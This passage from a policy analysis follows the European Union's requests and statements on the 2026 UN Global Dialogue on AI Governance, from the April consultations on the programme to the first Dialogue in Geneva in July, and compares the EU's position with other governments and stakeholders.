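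The EU listed many other possible subjects, including transparency, accountability, safety, multilingualism, gender equality, the environment and information integrity, which means keeping the information people rely on accurate and free from manipulation. It wanted human oversight and well-being to stay at the centre. Human oversight means people can check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong.

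The EU and the Group of 77 shared a concern about the environment. The Group of 77 complained that no session in the draft seemed to cover it, and pointed to the energy and water that data centres use and the minerals, often from developing countries, that go into AI hardware.

The EU was firmer on child safety, saying the Dialogue should "specifically address" it, along with children's rights in the use of AI. This would have added a topic to the programme, because neither the seven subjects in resolution 79/325 nor the co-chairs' four thematic clusters mention children. The Compact commits governments to make national policies on online child safety a priority by 2030, but in a chapter on the digital world in general, so the EU was asking the Dialogue to apply an existing commitment to AI.

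The EU also wanted governments to put into practice the "human-centric approach to the life cycle" of new technologies, a phrase that also comes from the Compact. The life cycle there starts before anyone designs a system and ends when its operator retires it, and includes testing, sale and use. A human-centric approach puts people's rights and interests first at each stage.

The EU called the Scientific Panel's work "essential as an analytical input" to these conversations, which fits the Panel's mandate to supply evidence. The draft programme gave the Panel one hour to present its first report. The Group of 77 doubted that this would leave enough time to question the experts, but the EU did not object.

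### How the two days should run

The EU welcomed the draft's overall structure but criticised much of the rest. It first objected to the balance between plenaries, where everyone meets in one room, and sessions that allow real exchange between governments and others. It counted more than one day of plenaries in the draft.

The United Nations timetable bears this out. Without the lunch breaks, the two days came to 14 hours:

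| Type of session | Hours | Who would speak |
|---|---|---|
| Two governmental plenaries | 2.5 | Heads of delegation and other senior officials |
| Three multistakeholder plenaries | 4 | Governments, companies, civil society, researchers and others |
| Plenary on the Scientific Panel's report | 1 | Panel members, with brief comments from others |
| Plenary on related initiatives | 1.5 | Invited representatives of those initiatives |
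| Two rounds of thematic discussions | 4 | Panellists, then governments and others who had signed up |
| Opening and closing ceremonies | 1 | Not stated |

The plenaries added up to nine hours, more than a full day of seven hours. But only the two governmental plenaries, at two and a half hours, limited other stakeholders to listening. The draft was therefore less dominated by governments than the EU's contrast between "multistakeholder sessions" and "plenary segments" implied. Format is a better argument for the EU's request, because people tend to read out prepared statements in a plenary, and the EU wanted "participatory and interactive sessions" that would lead to concrete proposals and new partnerships. It also wanted non-governmental groups to help organise sessions, and a mixture of participants in each so that governments and companies did not talk only among themselves.

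The Group of 77 asked for nearly the opposite at the same meeting. It wanted a longer governmental plenary, held in one part instead of two. In January the Group of 77 (2026) had called for "a strong intergovernmental foundation" to make states' priorities central to the results. Its worry about time was reasonable. Two and a half hours is enough for 50 speakers at three minutes each, the limit for individual delegations at the launch in September 2025, and the UN has 193 members. Small countries would probably be among those left out, although the draft encouraged groups of countries to make joint statements.

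Eight days later, 32 civil society organisations, including Derechos Digitales, went further than the EU by asking in a letter for at least half of the time to go to non-governmental participants. The co-chairs could not satisfy all three requests within two days.

The EU next complained about repetition. On the first day, both governmental plenaries and the multistakeholder plenary between them had the title "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches". A thematic discussion on the second day covered interoperable approaches again. The EU asked why the co-chairs had given one of the four clusters priority over the others.

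The EU probably said this to keep the other clusters, particularly human rights, from looking secondary. It still cared about interoperability. It had just named coherence among the main benefits of the Dialogue, and in May it said interoperability should be "one of the main objectives" of the meeting. The repetition was also mostly in the titles. The co-chairs' description of the governmental plenaries let ministers set out their general priorities, so a minister could have spent the whole time on schools or electricity.

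The session closest to the EU's central request was the plenary on related initiatives that opened the second day. The co-chairs planned to invite representatives of existing AI initiatives and ask how their efforts could complement each other. The EU considered the plenary time, which included this session, excessive. The Group of 77 suggested dropping the session's opening recap of the first day to free time for the thematic discussions. Neither the EU nor the Group of 77 proposed a longer discussion of existing initiatives.

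### A new title for the human rights cluster

The co-chairs had titled their fourth cluster "Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight". The EU proposed a title that began with "Respect for human rights" and went on to "the responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach to the lifecycle of AI".

The second half of the new title comes almost word for word from the Compact, which all UN members had adopted. Reusing agreed wording is a common tactic in UN drafting because governments find it awkward to reject language they have already accepted. In May, the EU explained that it had "reservations" about the original title because it put human rights on the same footing as transparency, accountability and human oversight. It said human rights are binding obligations, while the other three are mainly procedures and technical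 safeguards that help enforce those rights.

The distinction is sound, but the new title does not express it very well, because it still joins human rights to the other ideas with "and". The title also keeps only "respect" for human rights and drops their protection. In human rights law, a government respects a right by not violating it and protects a right by stopping others, such as companies, from violating it. The duty to protect matters a great deal here because private companies build most advanced AI. The title also drops human oversight, though the sentence that the EU borrowed from the Compact ends with "effective human oversight".

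In its last procedural point, the EU asked how the co-chairs would assign heads of delegation to the plenaries and thematic sessions. The draft had several slots for senior speakers but did not explain who would get which, something a minister would want to know when deciding whether to fly to Geneva. The Group of 77 had a similar question about how delegations would register to speak.

### The request to track what governments do

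Near the end, after restating its general commitment to AI governance based on human rights, the EU called for "a clear follow-up mechanism that tracks implementation of agreed principles". This was its most ambitious request, and it was meant to turn human rights commitments made in Geneva into "measurable accountability at national level".

The Brussels Times did not report that the EU wanted someone to check on governments. It also left out the Scientific Panel and the primacy of international law. It covered nearly everything else in the speech, including the EU's wish for better coordination, the proposed title and the question about heads of delegation.

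The EU's call for a follow-up mechanism was deliberate. Later in April the EU spoke at another consultation, which the ITU and Switzerland organised in Geneva. In the European Union's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the delegation said it would not repeat its detailed requests about structure, but it repeated this call word for word.

The Dialogue probably could not have tracked commitments in 2026, because its first session had no procedure for agreeing any. The co-chairs' summary would not be binding, and UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 gives the Dialogue no power to examine a country's record. The closest the resolution comes to monitoring is a paragraph that encourages UN agencies to report on "progress and challenges" in capacity-building, and that paragraph does not cover human rights.

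There was also little sign that governments would agree to such scrutiny. In February the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had repeated in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Other governments did not go that far, but many gave human rights less prominence than the EU did. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars compared the statements that delegations later made in Geneva. They found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights, while the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention them. They concluded that a human rights approach to AI divides states, and that wider access to the technology was a more promising subject for commitments.

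Leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is largely about human rights. The Group of 77's April statement, delivered by Uruguay, did not mention human rights either, but Uruguay raised them when it spoke for itself in July. Still, a government can care about human rights without wanting a new UN process to measure how well it protects them.

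The EU's two main requests, for a forum that connects existing work and for monitoring, are hard to reconcile. Such a forum depends on goodwill. Governments and organisations come because they can describe what they do, learn from others and leave without new obligations. Monitoring gives them a reason to send a junior official, say less or stay away. The Dialogue's universal mandate, which the EU valued highly, was probably easier to agree on because the Dialogue could require so little of participants.

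A new mechanism could also add to the fragmentation that the EU wanted to avoid. Expert committees already check whether countries comply with the main UN human rights treaties. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine every UN member's human rights record about once every five years. The United Nations Compact has its own follow-up arrangements, including a map of what UN bodies and others are doing to carry it out and an upcoming high-level review.

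The EU still had a serious point. Governments have signed many statements on AI, and the Scientific Panel would report in July that hardly anyone measures whether governance instruments work. A yearly discussion with no record of what happened in between could easily become the same speeches each year. If the mechanism tracked only obligations that countries had already accepted, it would not impose new ones. The Universal Periodic Review shows that nearly all governments will submit to questions about human rights when everyone has to. But the General Assembly explicitly gave the Human Rights Council that task in 2006, and it has given the Dialogue no similar task.

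Milder forms of follow-up were available. The civil society letter asked the co-chairs to publish reports on where participants agreed and disagreed, and to recommend which other bodies should take each issue further. That would track the discussion without judging any country and suit a forum meant to connect existing work. Governments could also report voluntarily on their own progress, as many already do on the Sustainable Development Goals, or raise AI in the Universal Periodic Review, an existing process. None of these would quite deliver "measurable accountability", since they would rely on governments to assess themselves or on bodies outside the Dialogue. The EU did not say who would do the measuring, what they would measure or what would happen to a country that did badly.

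### The twelve requests

Grouped by subject, the EU's requests on 8 April were:

1. Avoid further fragmentation and bring coherence to existing international initiatives on AI.
2. Frame the Dialogue around how AI can serve the public interest.
3. Build UN members' capacity in AI and their understanding of it, particularly for the benefit of developing countries.
4. Specifically address child safety and children's rights.
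5. Keep human oversight and well-being at the centre, and put the human-centric approach into practice throughout the life cycle of AI.
6. Use the Scientific Panel's work as evidence for the discussions.
7. Hold interactive sessions that lead to concrete proposals and partnerships, with active roles for all stakeholders.
8. Give multistakeholder sessions more time relative to plenaries.
9. Deal with the duplicate first-day sessions on interoperable governance approaches.
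10. Rename the fourth thematic cluster.
11. Explain how heads of delegation will be assigned to sessions.
12. Set up a follow-up mechanism that tracks agreed principles and makes human rights commitments measurable at national level.

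## The consultations from April to June 2026

At the Geneva consultation later in April, the European Union read nearly the same speech but left out its detailed requests about the programme. It kept the warning about further fragmentation and added that interaction between New York and Geneva was key to the Dialogue's success. The General Assembly sits in New York, while the ITU and the UN's human rights office are in Geneva.

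In both cities the EU promised a written submission by the end of April. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue, the submissions are on a Consultations page, but searches found no public copy of the EU's. It is therefore unknown whether or when the EU sent it, or what it contained. The UN gives 30 April as the closing date but may have accepted late submissions, since Paula Westenberger, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, submitted *Dr Paula Westenberger's response to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) on 7 May.

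### The EU's statement of 14 May

Daphné Barbotte of the EU's UN delegation gave the fullest public account of the EU's position in a speech in New York on 14 May, partly in Spanish and French. The European Union's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) turned the general request for coherence into proposals about law, audits and future meetings.

The EU wanted compatible approaches "building on existing binding frameworks", which it said would help to prevent regulatory arbitrage, especially for systemic and universal risks. It accepted that countries with different legal traditions and levels of development would govern AI differently, but wanted them all to share a binding minimum, above all international human rights law. This goes further than interoperability, which by itself would not stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules.

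The EU did not say which binding frameworks it meant. Human rights treaties are the most likely candidates, since most UN members already belong to several, but they contain no rules on how to test an AI system. The Council of Europe's convention covers AI, but most countries have not joined it. The AI Act is the most detailed option, and the EU used some of its terms, including the categories of "high-risk" systems and "systemic" risks. The EU also offered to share its experience of harmonising policy among its members. A delegate from outside Europe could reasonably have taken all this as an invitation to move towards EU law.

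The EU was more specific about audits. It argued that companies' own assessments are not enough and that independent assessors should be able to examine a system throughout its life cycle, as already happens in cybersecurity and safety engineering. It said agreement on shared audit methods, certification and evaluation frameworks for high-risk systems would be "a concrete and high-value output of the Dialogue".

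This is probably the most useful idea in the speech, because auditors in two countries can use the same method even if their laws differ. It is slightly awkward for the EU, since the AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk systems check their own compliance. A two-day meeting without negotiations cannot adopt an audit method, but at most it could encourage experts to write one.

In April, the EU's position on developing countries was mainly about sharing knowledge and experience. Now it wanted the Dialogue to discuss who controls data and computing power, and to explore ways of helping developing countries build "sovereign capacity across the full AI stack", from chips and data centres to finished applications. It pointed out that AI systems trained mostly on a few languages give less accurate and more expensive results to people who speak other languages. This was much closer to what the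 Group of 77 had asked for, although the EU still did not mention a fund or a sum of money.

The EU also wanted more attention to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because existing frameworks do not adequately address control and accountability.

The EU still objected to a cluster that put human rights on the same footing as transparency, accountability and human oversight, but this time it did not propose a new title. Elsewhere in the speech, it called those three safeguards a precondition for testing whether AI systems comply with human rights. Both claims can be true, since a safeguard may be essential to a right without being a right itself. But sharing a session matters less when the subjects depend closely on each other.

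The EU also wanted the online protection of women and girls to be an "absolute priority", and the protection of children and older people to be a "separate, frontline issue". Interoperability was already one of the main objectives and capacity-building a cornerstone, so the two-day Dialogue would have little time for each.

### Reviewing the old forums and planning for 2027

In the Spanish part of her speech, Barbotte asked the Dialogue to assess honestly which existing forums had worked, which had duplicated effort, and where real gaps remained. The European Union wanted this review to cover the main UN agencies as well as forums outside the UN. It particularly wanted to hear from countries and regional bodies, such as the African Union and ASEAN, that had developed their own approaches outside the EU and the OECD.

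A review of this kind would have given the warning about fragmentation some practical effect, because governments cannot merge or close duplicate forums until somebody identifies them. It would also have been uncomfortable, because the ITU and UNESCO were coordinating the Dialogue and were among the bodies up for review. The EU did not say who should carry out the review.

The French part dealt with the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions. The EU suggested that people who had attended a thematic session could form an informal group, run it themselves and admit others who had missed the session. It also suggested regular thematic consultations open to all governments and stakeholders. It wanted the co-chairs' summary to record disagreements as well as agreements, analyse where international frameworks were incomplete or inadequate, and recommend an agenda for the work between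 sessions, so that the 2027 Dialogue would not have to start from zero.

In the speech, the EU left out its April call for a mechanism to track whether governments kept their human rights commitments. It gave no reason and may not have wanted to repeat itself. Its May proposals were much easier to carry out, since the co-chairs wrote the summary and anyone could join an informal group. But four groups and a series of consultations would mean still more meetings for small delegations.

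### What others meant by fragmentation

Much of the submission from CCIA, a technology trade association, matched the EU's position. CCIA wanted the Dialogue to complement existing efforts, reduce fragmentation, hold interactive sessions and keep participants in contact between meetings. But it wanted countries to base their rules on voluntary international standards from industry-led bodies, and the Dialogue not to seek "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". It praised the Hiroshima Process for avoiding burdensome reporting. The EU had also listed the process as a useful reference, but wanted independent checks as well.

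CCIA's list of barriers also shows how broadly the word "fragmentation" can be used. CCIA complained about differences between national AI laws, which is fragmentation in the ordinary sense, but also about requirements to store data locally, disclose source code or pay for publicly available training data. If every country adopted those requirements in identical words, the rules would no longer be fragmented, but CCIA would presumably object to them even more.

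Digital rights groups took coherence to mean stronger protection. In April six of them, including Global Partners Digital in London and Fundación Karisma in Colombia, warned that the Dialogue could become another forum without a clear focus. Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026) describes their three priorities: "red lines" for uses of AI that nobody should allow, clear standards for human oversight, and human rights due diligence, which means looking for possible harm to people's rights and addressing it.

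A larger coalition of 25 organisations made a joint submission in May, according to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026). The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for coherence across AI governance processes and close links with the UN human rights office's work.

Other groups put more weight on money and responsibility. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, wanted clear ways to coordinate the AI summits, the Global Partnership and several UN forums, and backed the proposed Global Fund on AI (GSA, 2026). The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm. Under this principle, which comes from environmental law, all countries share a duty, but rich ones should do more because they have more money and did more to cause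 the problem. The Forum applied it to the digital economy, saying the South had borne a disproportionate share of the long-term costs. By this principle, a coherent baseline could still be unfair if it gave every country the same duties.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, supported interoperability but warned that identical or overly centralised rules would make regulatory capture easier. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, and it is easier for a company that has only one rulebook to influence. Bryson wanted countries to be free to choose which harms to police, as long as they did not burden international business unnecessarily.

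Bryson did not reject common rules altogether, and suggested that the UN could help negotiate treaties on dominant international services such as web search. Bryson also rated the EU among the best-regulated places for AI and said its main problem was a lack of enforcement, which greater compatibility with other countries' rules would not fix.

The UN's form let respondents tick up to four of the seven subjects in resolution 79/325. CCIA, Bryson and the Brussels think tank CFG all ticked interoperability. CFG and Bryson also ticked human rights and transparency, while CCIA ticked neither. The respondents who ticked interoperability therefore included some who wanted stricter rules and some who wanted lighter ones.

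In its submission, the OECD (2026) supported the Dialogue's aim of building on ongoing efforts and promoting compatible approaches. It had an interest in this aim because many of those efforts are its own.

Proposals for follow-up also differed in what they would track. The closest to the EU's April request came from the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and civil society. They wanted governments and companies to make concrete commitments, with mechanisms to hold them to account (CCG and GNI, 2026).

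| Organisation | Remedy it favoured | What to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A binding minimum and shared audit methods | Human rights commitments (April); unfinished work for 2027 (May) |
| CCIA | Voluntary international standards | Progress in adopting AI |
| CCG and GNI | Commitments based on international law | Whether governments and companies keep them |
| GSA | Coordination between existing forums | Financing |

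### What the 1,532 submissions show

The UN received 1,532 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every regional group. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of respondent. Countries largely absent from the earlier AI initiatives were therefore well represented, at least by number of submissions.

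The South African news site IT-Online reported that governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, human oversight and the social, economic and cultural implications of AI also ranked high. IT-Online did not mention interoperability, the EU's central concern, among the high-ranking subjects. It may have come just below them, but there is no sign that any group put it first.

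The gap between governments and other participants makes sense. Many of the governments at the UN represent developing countries, and a ministry without computing power or trained staff cannot do much with a safety standard. A campaign group or a university researcher is more likely to worry about what AI systems do to people.

These figures reflect the views of those who chose to respond, not world opinion. The UN counted submissions, so one from a coalition of 25 organisations could count the same as one from a single academic. According to the South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, the co-chairs asked for views in a letter of 18 March. They published the draft programme two weeks later, so the earliest respondents answered without it.

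More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for the process to continue after July. The General Assembly had already scheduled a second session for 2027, so this was mainly support for work between the two sessions or for continuing the Dialogue after the second. The EU's proposals for working groups and regular consultations fit well with this.

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, praised the UN for asking which existing initiatives the Dialogue should build on and what it could add, rather than assuming that the Dialogue was worthwhile. But they found it unclear how the organisers would use the answers.

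### How the co-chairs settled the themes

The co-chairs kept their four clusters but changed two of the titles. In the United Nations draft, the cluster on AI opportunities covered "societal, cultural and economic dimensions", and the new title added ethical, linguistic and technical dimensions. In the safety cluster's title, "responsible and interoperable approaches" became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Both changes brought the titles closer to the wording of resolution 79/325.

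The human rights title did not change, so the EU got neither its new wording nor a separation of human rights from transparency and oversight. It did get a cluster with human rights at the front, which some stakeholders had also wanted. Digital Watch reported that co-chair Rein Tammsaar said in April that these stakeholders were calling for human rights to be a theme of its own.

There was little pressure for bigger changes. According to the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the co-chairs said at an event with experts from Europe, Canada and Latin America that governments had received their first draft well. The co-chairs made few changes, which suggests that this was broadly true, although organisers tend to say such things.

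On 13 May the co-chairs invited applications to lead the thematic discussions. Each discussion would have one leader from government and one from outside it, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The co-chairs received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations and announced their choices on 8 June, the UN (2026) said.

| Cluster | Government co-lead | Other co-lead |
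|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon | Rashid Khan, Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | Dominic Alexander Smith, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Human rights | Óscar López Águeda, Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

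All four government co-leads were ministers. Spain's role as a co-lead gave the EU some influence over the cluster whose title it disliked, because the co-leads would open the sessions, help finish their programmes and record the main ideas for follow-up. Costa Rica co-led the work on interoperability, and its minister later warned in Geneva against uniform rules.

The letter of 8 June also opened registration for speakers, with an online system for governments and a separate form for everyone else. That answered the Group of 77's question about how to sign up. The EU had asked in April how the co-chairs would divide heads of delegation between sessions, but the letter did not explain this. The EU's complaint about repetition had little effect, since the final programme used "inclusive and interoperable approaches" in the titles of both the governmental and multistakeholder plenaries, according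 to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### Questions for the Scientific Panel

On 19 June the General Assembly met the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Barbotte asked them more than a dozen questions on the EU's behalf, including which AI risks diplomats were underestimating, how the Panel would gather evidence from countries with little data, and whether it would look beyond language models to robots and industrial systems.

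The EU noted that many of the Panel's members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice. The EU said that organisations connected to members should have no access to the Panel's internal discussions. It also asked how the Panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in its report.

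AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up, so the EU suggested nine subjects for shorter thematic briefs: recent developments in AI, the environment, human rights due diligence, education, the labour market, children, cybersecurity, malicious use by non-state groups, and AI's benefits for development and well-being. It is surprising that none of these was about whether AI rules work or fit together, because five weeks earlier the EU had wanted the Dialogue to find out which existing mechanisms had worked. Independent researchers would be better placed to judge that than diplomats whose governments fund and belong to those mechanisms.

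The EU asked how the Panel, which may not recommend policies, would tell governments that the evidence showed a clear need for action. It also asked how the Panel would make sure that its findings informed the Dialogue, which was about two weeks away. The Panel had not yet published its report, so delegations would have little time to read it.

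## The first Dialogue in Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

The Dialogue opened a week of UN digital meetings in Geneva, ahead of the ITU's AI for Good summit and the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. On Monday 6 July, the Scientific Panel presented its report, governments and other participants made statements, and two of the four thematic clusters met at the same time in the afternoon. The other two met on Tuesday morning. Three plenaries followed, on existing AI initiatives, governments' priorities and how to continue the discussion.

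The EU and the co-chairs give different attendance figures. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The EU figure probably counts people who registered and the co-chairs' figure people who attended, because co-chair Rein Tammsaar said in his closing speech that 4,200 had registered.

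In the advisory body's 2024 count, only 75 UN members had joined at least one of the seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Even by the lower country figure, more than 80 of those 118 must have sent someone to Geneva.

### What became of the EU's procedural requests

The final programme, which eTrade for all published, differed from the April draft in several ways. The hours below leave out the opening and closing ceremonies.

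| EU request in April | Draft programme | Final programme |
|---|---|---|
| More multistakeholder time relative to plenaries | 9 hours of plenaries, 4 of thematic discussions | 8.5 hours of plenaries, 5 of thematic discussions |
| Deal with duplicate first-day sessions on interoperable approaches | Three plenaries with the same title, all on the first day | Three plenaries with the same title, two of them on the first day |
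| Rename the human rights cluster | "Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight" | Same title |
| Explain how heads of delegation will be assigned to sessions | No explanation | A speakers' list based on registration |

The thematic discussions gained an hour and the plenaries lost half an hour, a small move in the direction the EU wanted. But government plenaries grew from 2.5 hours to 3.5, while multistakeholder plenaries shrank from 4 hours to 2.5. The Group of 77 had asked for more government time, so it could claim at least as much success as the EU. No public evidence links the changes to either request.

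The three plenaries with a shared title kept the phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches", but most ministers used their time to describe national plans.

The clusters on interoperability and human rights, the EU's two main concerns, met at the same hour on Tuesday, so a delegation with one person in Geneva had to choose between them. The EU had not raised this scheduling problem in April.

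Presidents and prime ministers spoke first, followed by deputy prime ministers, groups of states and ministers. The time limits were much the same as at the 2025 launch, with three minutes for most countries. The transcripts show 56 speakers in the governmental plenaries, and the co-chairs apologised to those who did not get to speak.

### The Secretary-General's proposals

António Guterres set out four priorities in his opening speech, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The first was safety. He wanted countries to agree on how to test advanced systems, measure their risks and assign responsibility, and warned that "a patchwork of incompatible rules" would raise costs and protect no one. His warning was closer to the EU's April warning about fragmentation than anything in the EU's Geneva statement was.

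Under the same heading, he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies. They should run child-specific safety tests, with independent oversight, before releasing any system that children can use. Their systems should never generate sexual images of children, and they should detect, report and remove such images. When a child shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

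Guterres's second priority was human rights, including the principle that people must make high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing, even if they use information from a machine. The third was capacity. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and said more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. The fourth was transparency about AI's environmental impact. He asked every major AI company to publish its carbon, water and land footprint and to power all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030.

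Guterres also called for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control, though he acknowledged that the Dialogue covered only civilian AI.

Most of the proposals depended on companies or donors, and the Dialogue could not adopt them. But they made child safety one of the meeting's main subjects, as the EU had asked in April. The EU's request may have made no difference, because so many others raised the subject, including UNESCO, which announced work on a new global instrument to protect children and young people.

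### The EU's statement

Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's technology department, spoke for the EU on the second day. The written version, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), focuses mostly on evidence. It argues that "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one" and that governments are basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. It says the Scientific Panel should supply a factual baseline and must therefore work "free of any external pressure or influence".

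The written statement also warns that AI can manipulate, exploit and harm children, and calls on governments to protect their rights and development. Other risks it lists include attacks on power grids, AI's use of energy and water, and the replacement of artists and journalists without adequate pay. Much of the text promotes Europe's own plans, such as large public computing centres and an "AI-first approach" to industry.

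In the text, the EU said that success would mean clarity about the opportunities and challenges, and a willingness to keep working together "in structured and transparent ways". The text does not contain the words "fragmentation", "coherence" or "interoperability", and it does not repeat April's request for a mechanism to track whether governments keep their promises.

Viola delivered a shorter version, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He kept the general point about evidence and a sentence on children but dropped the line on the Panel's independence and the definition of success.

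The EU gave no reason for leaving out its earlier requests. It had already made its case to the co-chairs in April and May, and a short speech to ministers is a poor place for detailed advice on procedure. But three months earlier, the EU had called avoiding fragmentation "of utmost importance". It may not have changed its mind, but it evidently gave other points priority in the speech.

Some EU member states did raise fragmentation. The Irish minister said everyone had a duty to address fragmentation in global governance, and Czechia asked for "interoperability rather than fragmentation". The Dutch minister came closest to the EU's spring position. She called interoperability "the organizing principle for this next phase" and said it did not mean one rulebook for the world. She said different national frameworks should rest on common international standards and human rights law, so that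 companies and governments do not face "patchworks that no one can navigate". France's minister asked for AI that was "safe, interoperable, reliable", but did not mention fragmentation in the English interpretation of her speech.

Austria went further than the EU and called for a binding global framework, arguing that voluntary guidelines were not enough. Its state secretary pointed out that 27 countries had quickly agreed on a European charter on digital sovereignty and concluded that the world could do the same. The comparison is weak, because EU members already share courts and a parliament and have made laws together for decades.

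### What other governments said

The United States, which had stayed away from the launch and voted against the Panel's members, took part this time. Its representative, Katie Strickland, talked mainly about getting more people to use AI. She said industry understood where the technology was heading and government did not, so voluntary cooperation between them was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up. The EU had argued almost the reverse in May, saying voluntary disclosure could not sustain trust by itself. Strickland hoped that exporting American AI would lead to "bilateral diplomacy" with partner countries. She had not mentioned the Dialogue or the Panel when her microphone cut off while she was inviting others to join the United States.

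China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, again supported the UN as the primary channel for governing AI. He said every country had an equal right to develop and benefit from the technology, and that free Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had made it cheaper to adopt. Li wanted governance frameworks, standards and norms "based on broad international consensus", and he invited delegates to a Chinese meeting on AI governance in Shanghai later that month.

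Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China said it would use to support other countries. The group wanted AI rules and standards to be interoperable. It also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, and wanted developers to obey the laws of every country where people use their products. Complying with all those laws could cost a company as much as the fragmentation that interoperability is supposed to reduce.

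For the Group of 77, AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc set out four priorities:

- permanent international support for building capacity in AI
- voluntary financing to pay for it
- a Dialogue that leads to partnerships and practical help
- more coherence across the UN system

The last of these resembles the EU's request for coherence but is narrower, because it concerns the UN's own agencies and not the G7 or the OECD. The bloc also said that states must remain at the centre of the process, with respect for their sovereignty and "policy space" (their freedom to choose their own policies). South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly argued that a handful of large economies could not decide for everyone how to govern AI.

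The Group of 77's text does not mention human rights, as EJIL: Talk! pointed out, but it calls transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination "essential" and adds that countries need support to put them into practice. These measures are much the same as those in the human rights cluster, so the disagreement with the EU is at least partly about what to call them and who should pay for them.

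Smaller and poorer countries explained why common rules could be hard for them. Malawi's minister said his country was expected to meet the same high standards as others without having their scale, and had to choose between accepting too much risk and being left behind. It needed investment in energy, computing power and skills. These constraints are a serious objection to the binding minimum that the EU proposed in May. Indonesia, a much larger country, summed up its position as "capacity before compliance".

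Rwanda was more concerned about the lack of common rules. Its minister said African companies found it hard to expand "when every market has a different rulebook", and described efforts to harmonise regulation across the continent. For a company in a small market, shared rules with neighbouring countries could be more useful than a global agreement.

The Maldives wanted countries to treat interoperability as a principle of governance. Unlike the EU, the Maldivian minister used the word to mean public computer systems that let a government add new tools gradually without losing control. Lesotho and Kenya also used it partly in this sense, so broad support for "interoperability" in Geneva was not always support for compatible laws.

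### The "Dialogue of Dialogues" and the Partnerships Hub

Two plenaries on Tuesday afternoon were meant to connect the Dialogue with other work on AI. In the first, a moderator asked how the Dialogue could avoid "creating additional fragmentation". One panellist suggested learning from internet governance, where companies, engineers, governments and civil society have worked together for decades. He recommended human rights law as the common framework and wanted the people most at risk from AI to help set priorities.

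UN officials used the same session to present an updated AI Resource Hub, an online directory of UN bodies' AI work. Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO said the data covered 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 involved more than one entity. If the 87 are part of the 623, about six in seven initiatives involved a single entity. The directory can help officials find overlapping projects, but combining them would take further work.

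The co-chairs said the closing plenary, called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", was meant to find areas of agreement and show how different initiatives could "inform and reinforce one another". Iceland's president, Microsoft's Brad Smith and a representative of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, gave speeches. A panel of four followed, then the leaders of the thematic discussions reported back for two minutes each. A few governments and organisations spoke at the end.

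None of the session's main speakers or panellists represented the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe, although its name suggests a conversation between the forums that already deal with AI. The session mostly connected the Dialogue's four clusters. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said the UN could be "a reference point and a gathering" for processes such as the G7 and G20. He also admitted that the UN had to make its own work more coherent.

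Participants had more specific ideas about how to make these connections:

- Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI passed on a suggestion to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four clusters, so that research would reach the right discussion.
- Emma Theofelus, Namibia's technology minister, wanted a shared but flexible framework by May 2027 that small countries could adapt for their own laws.
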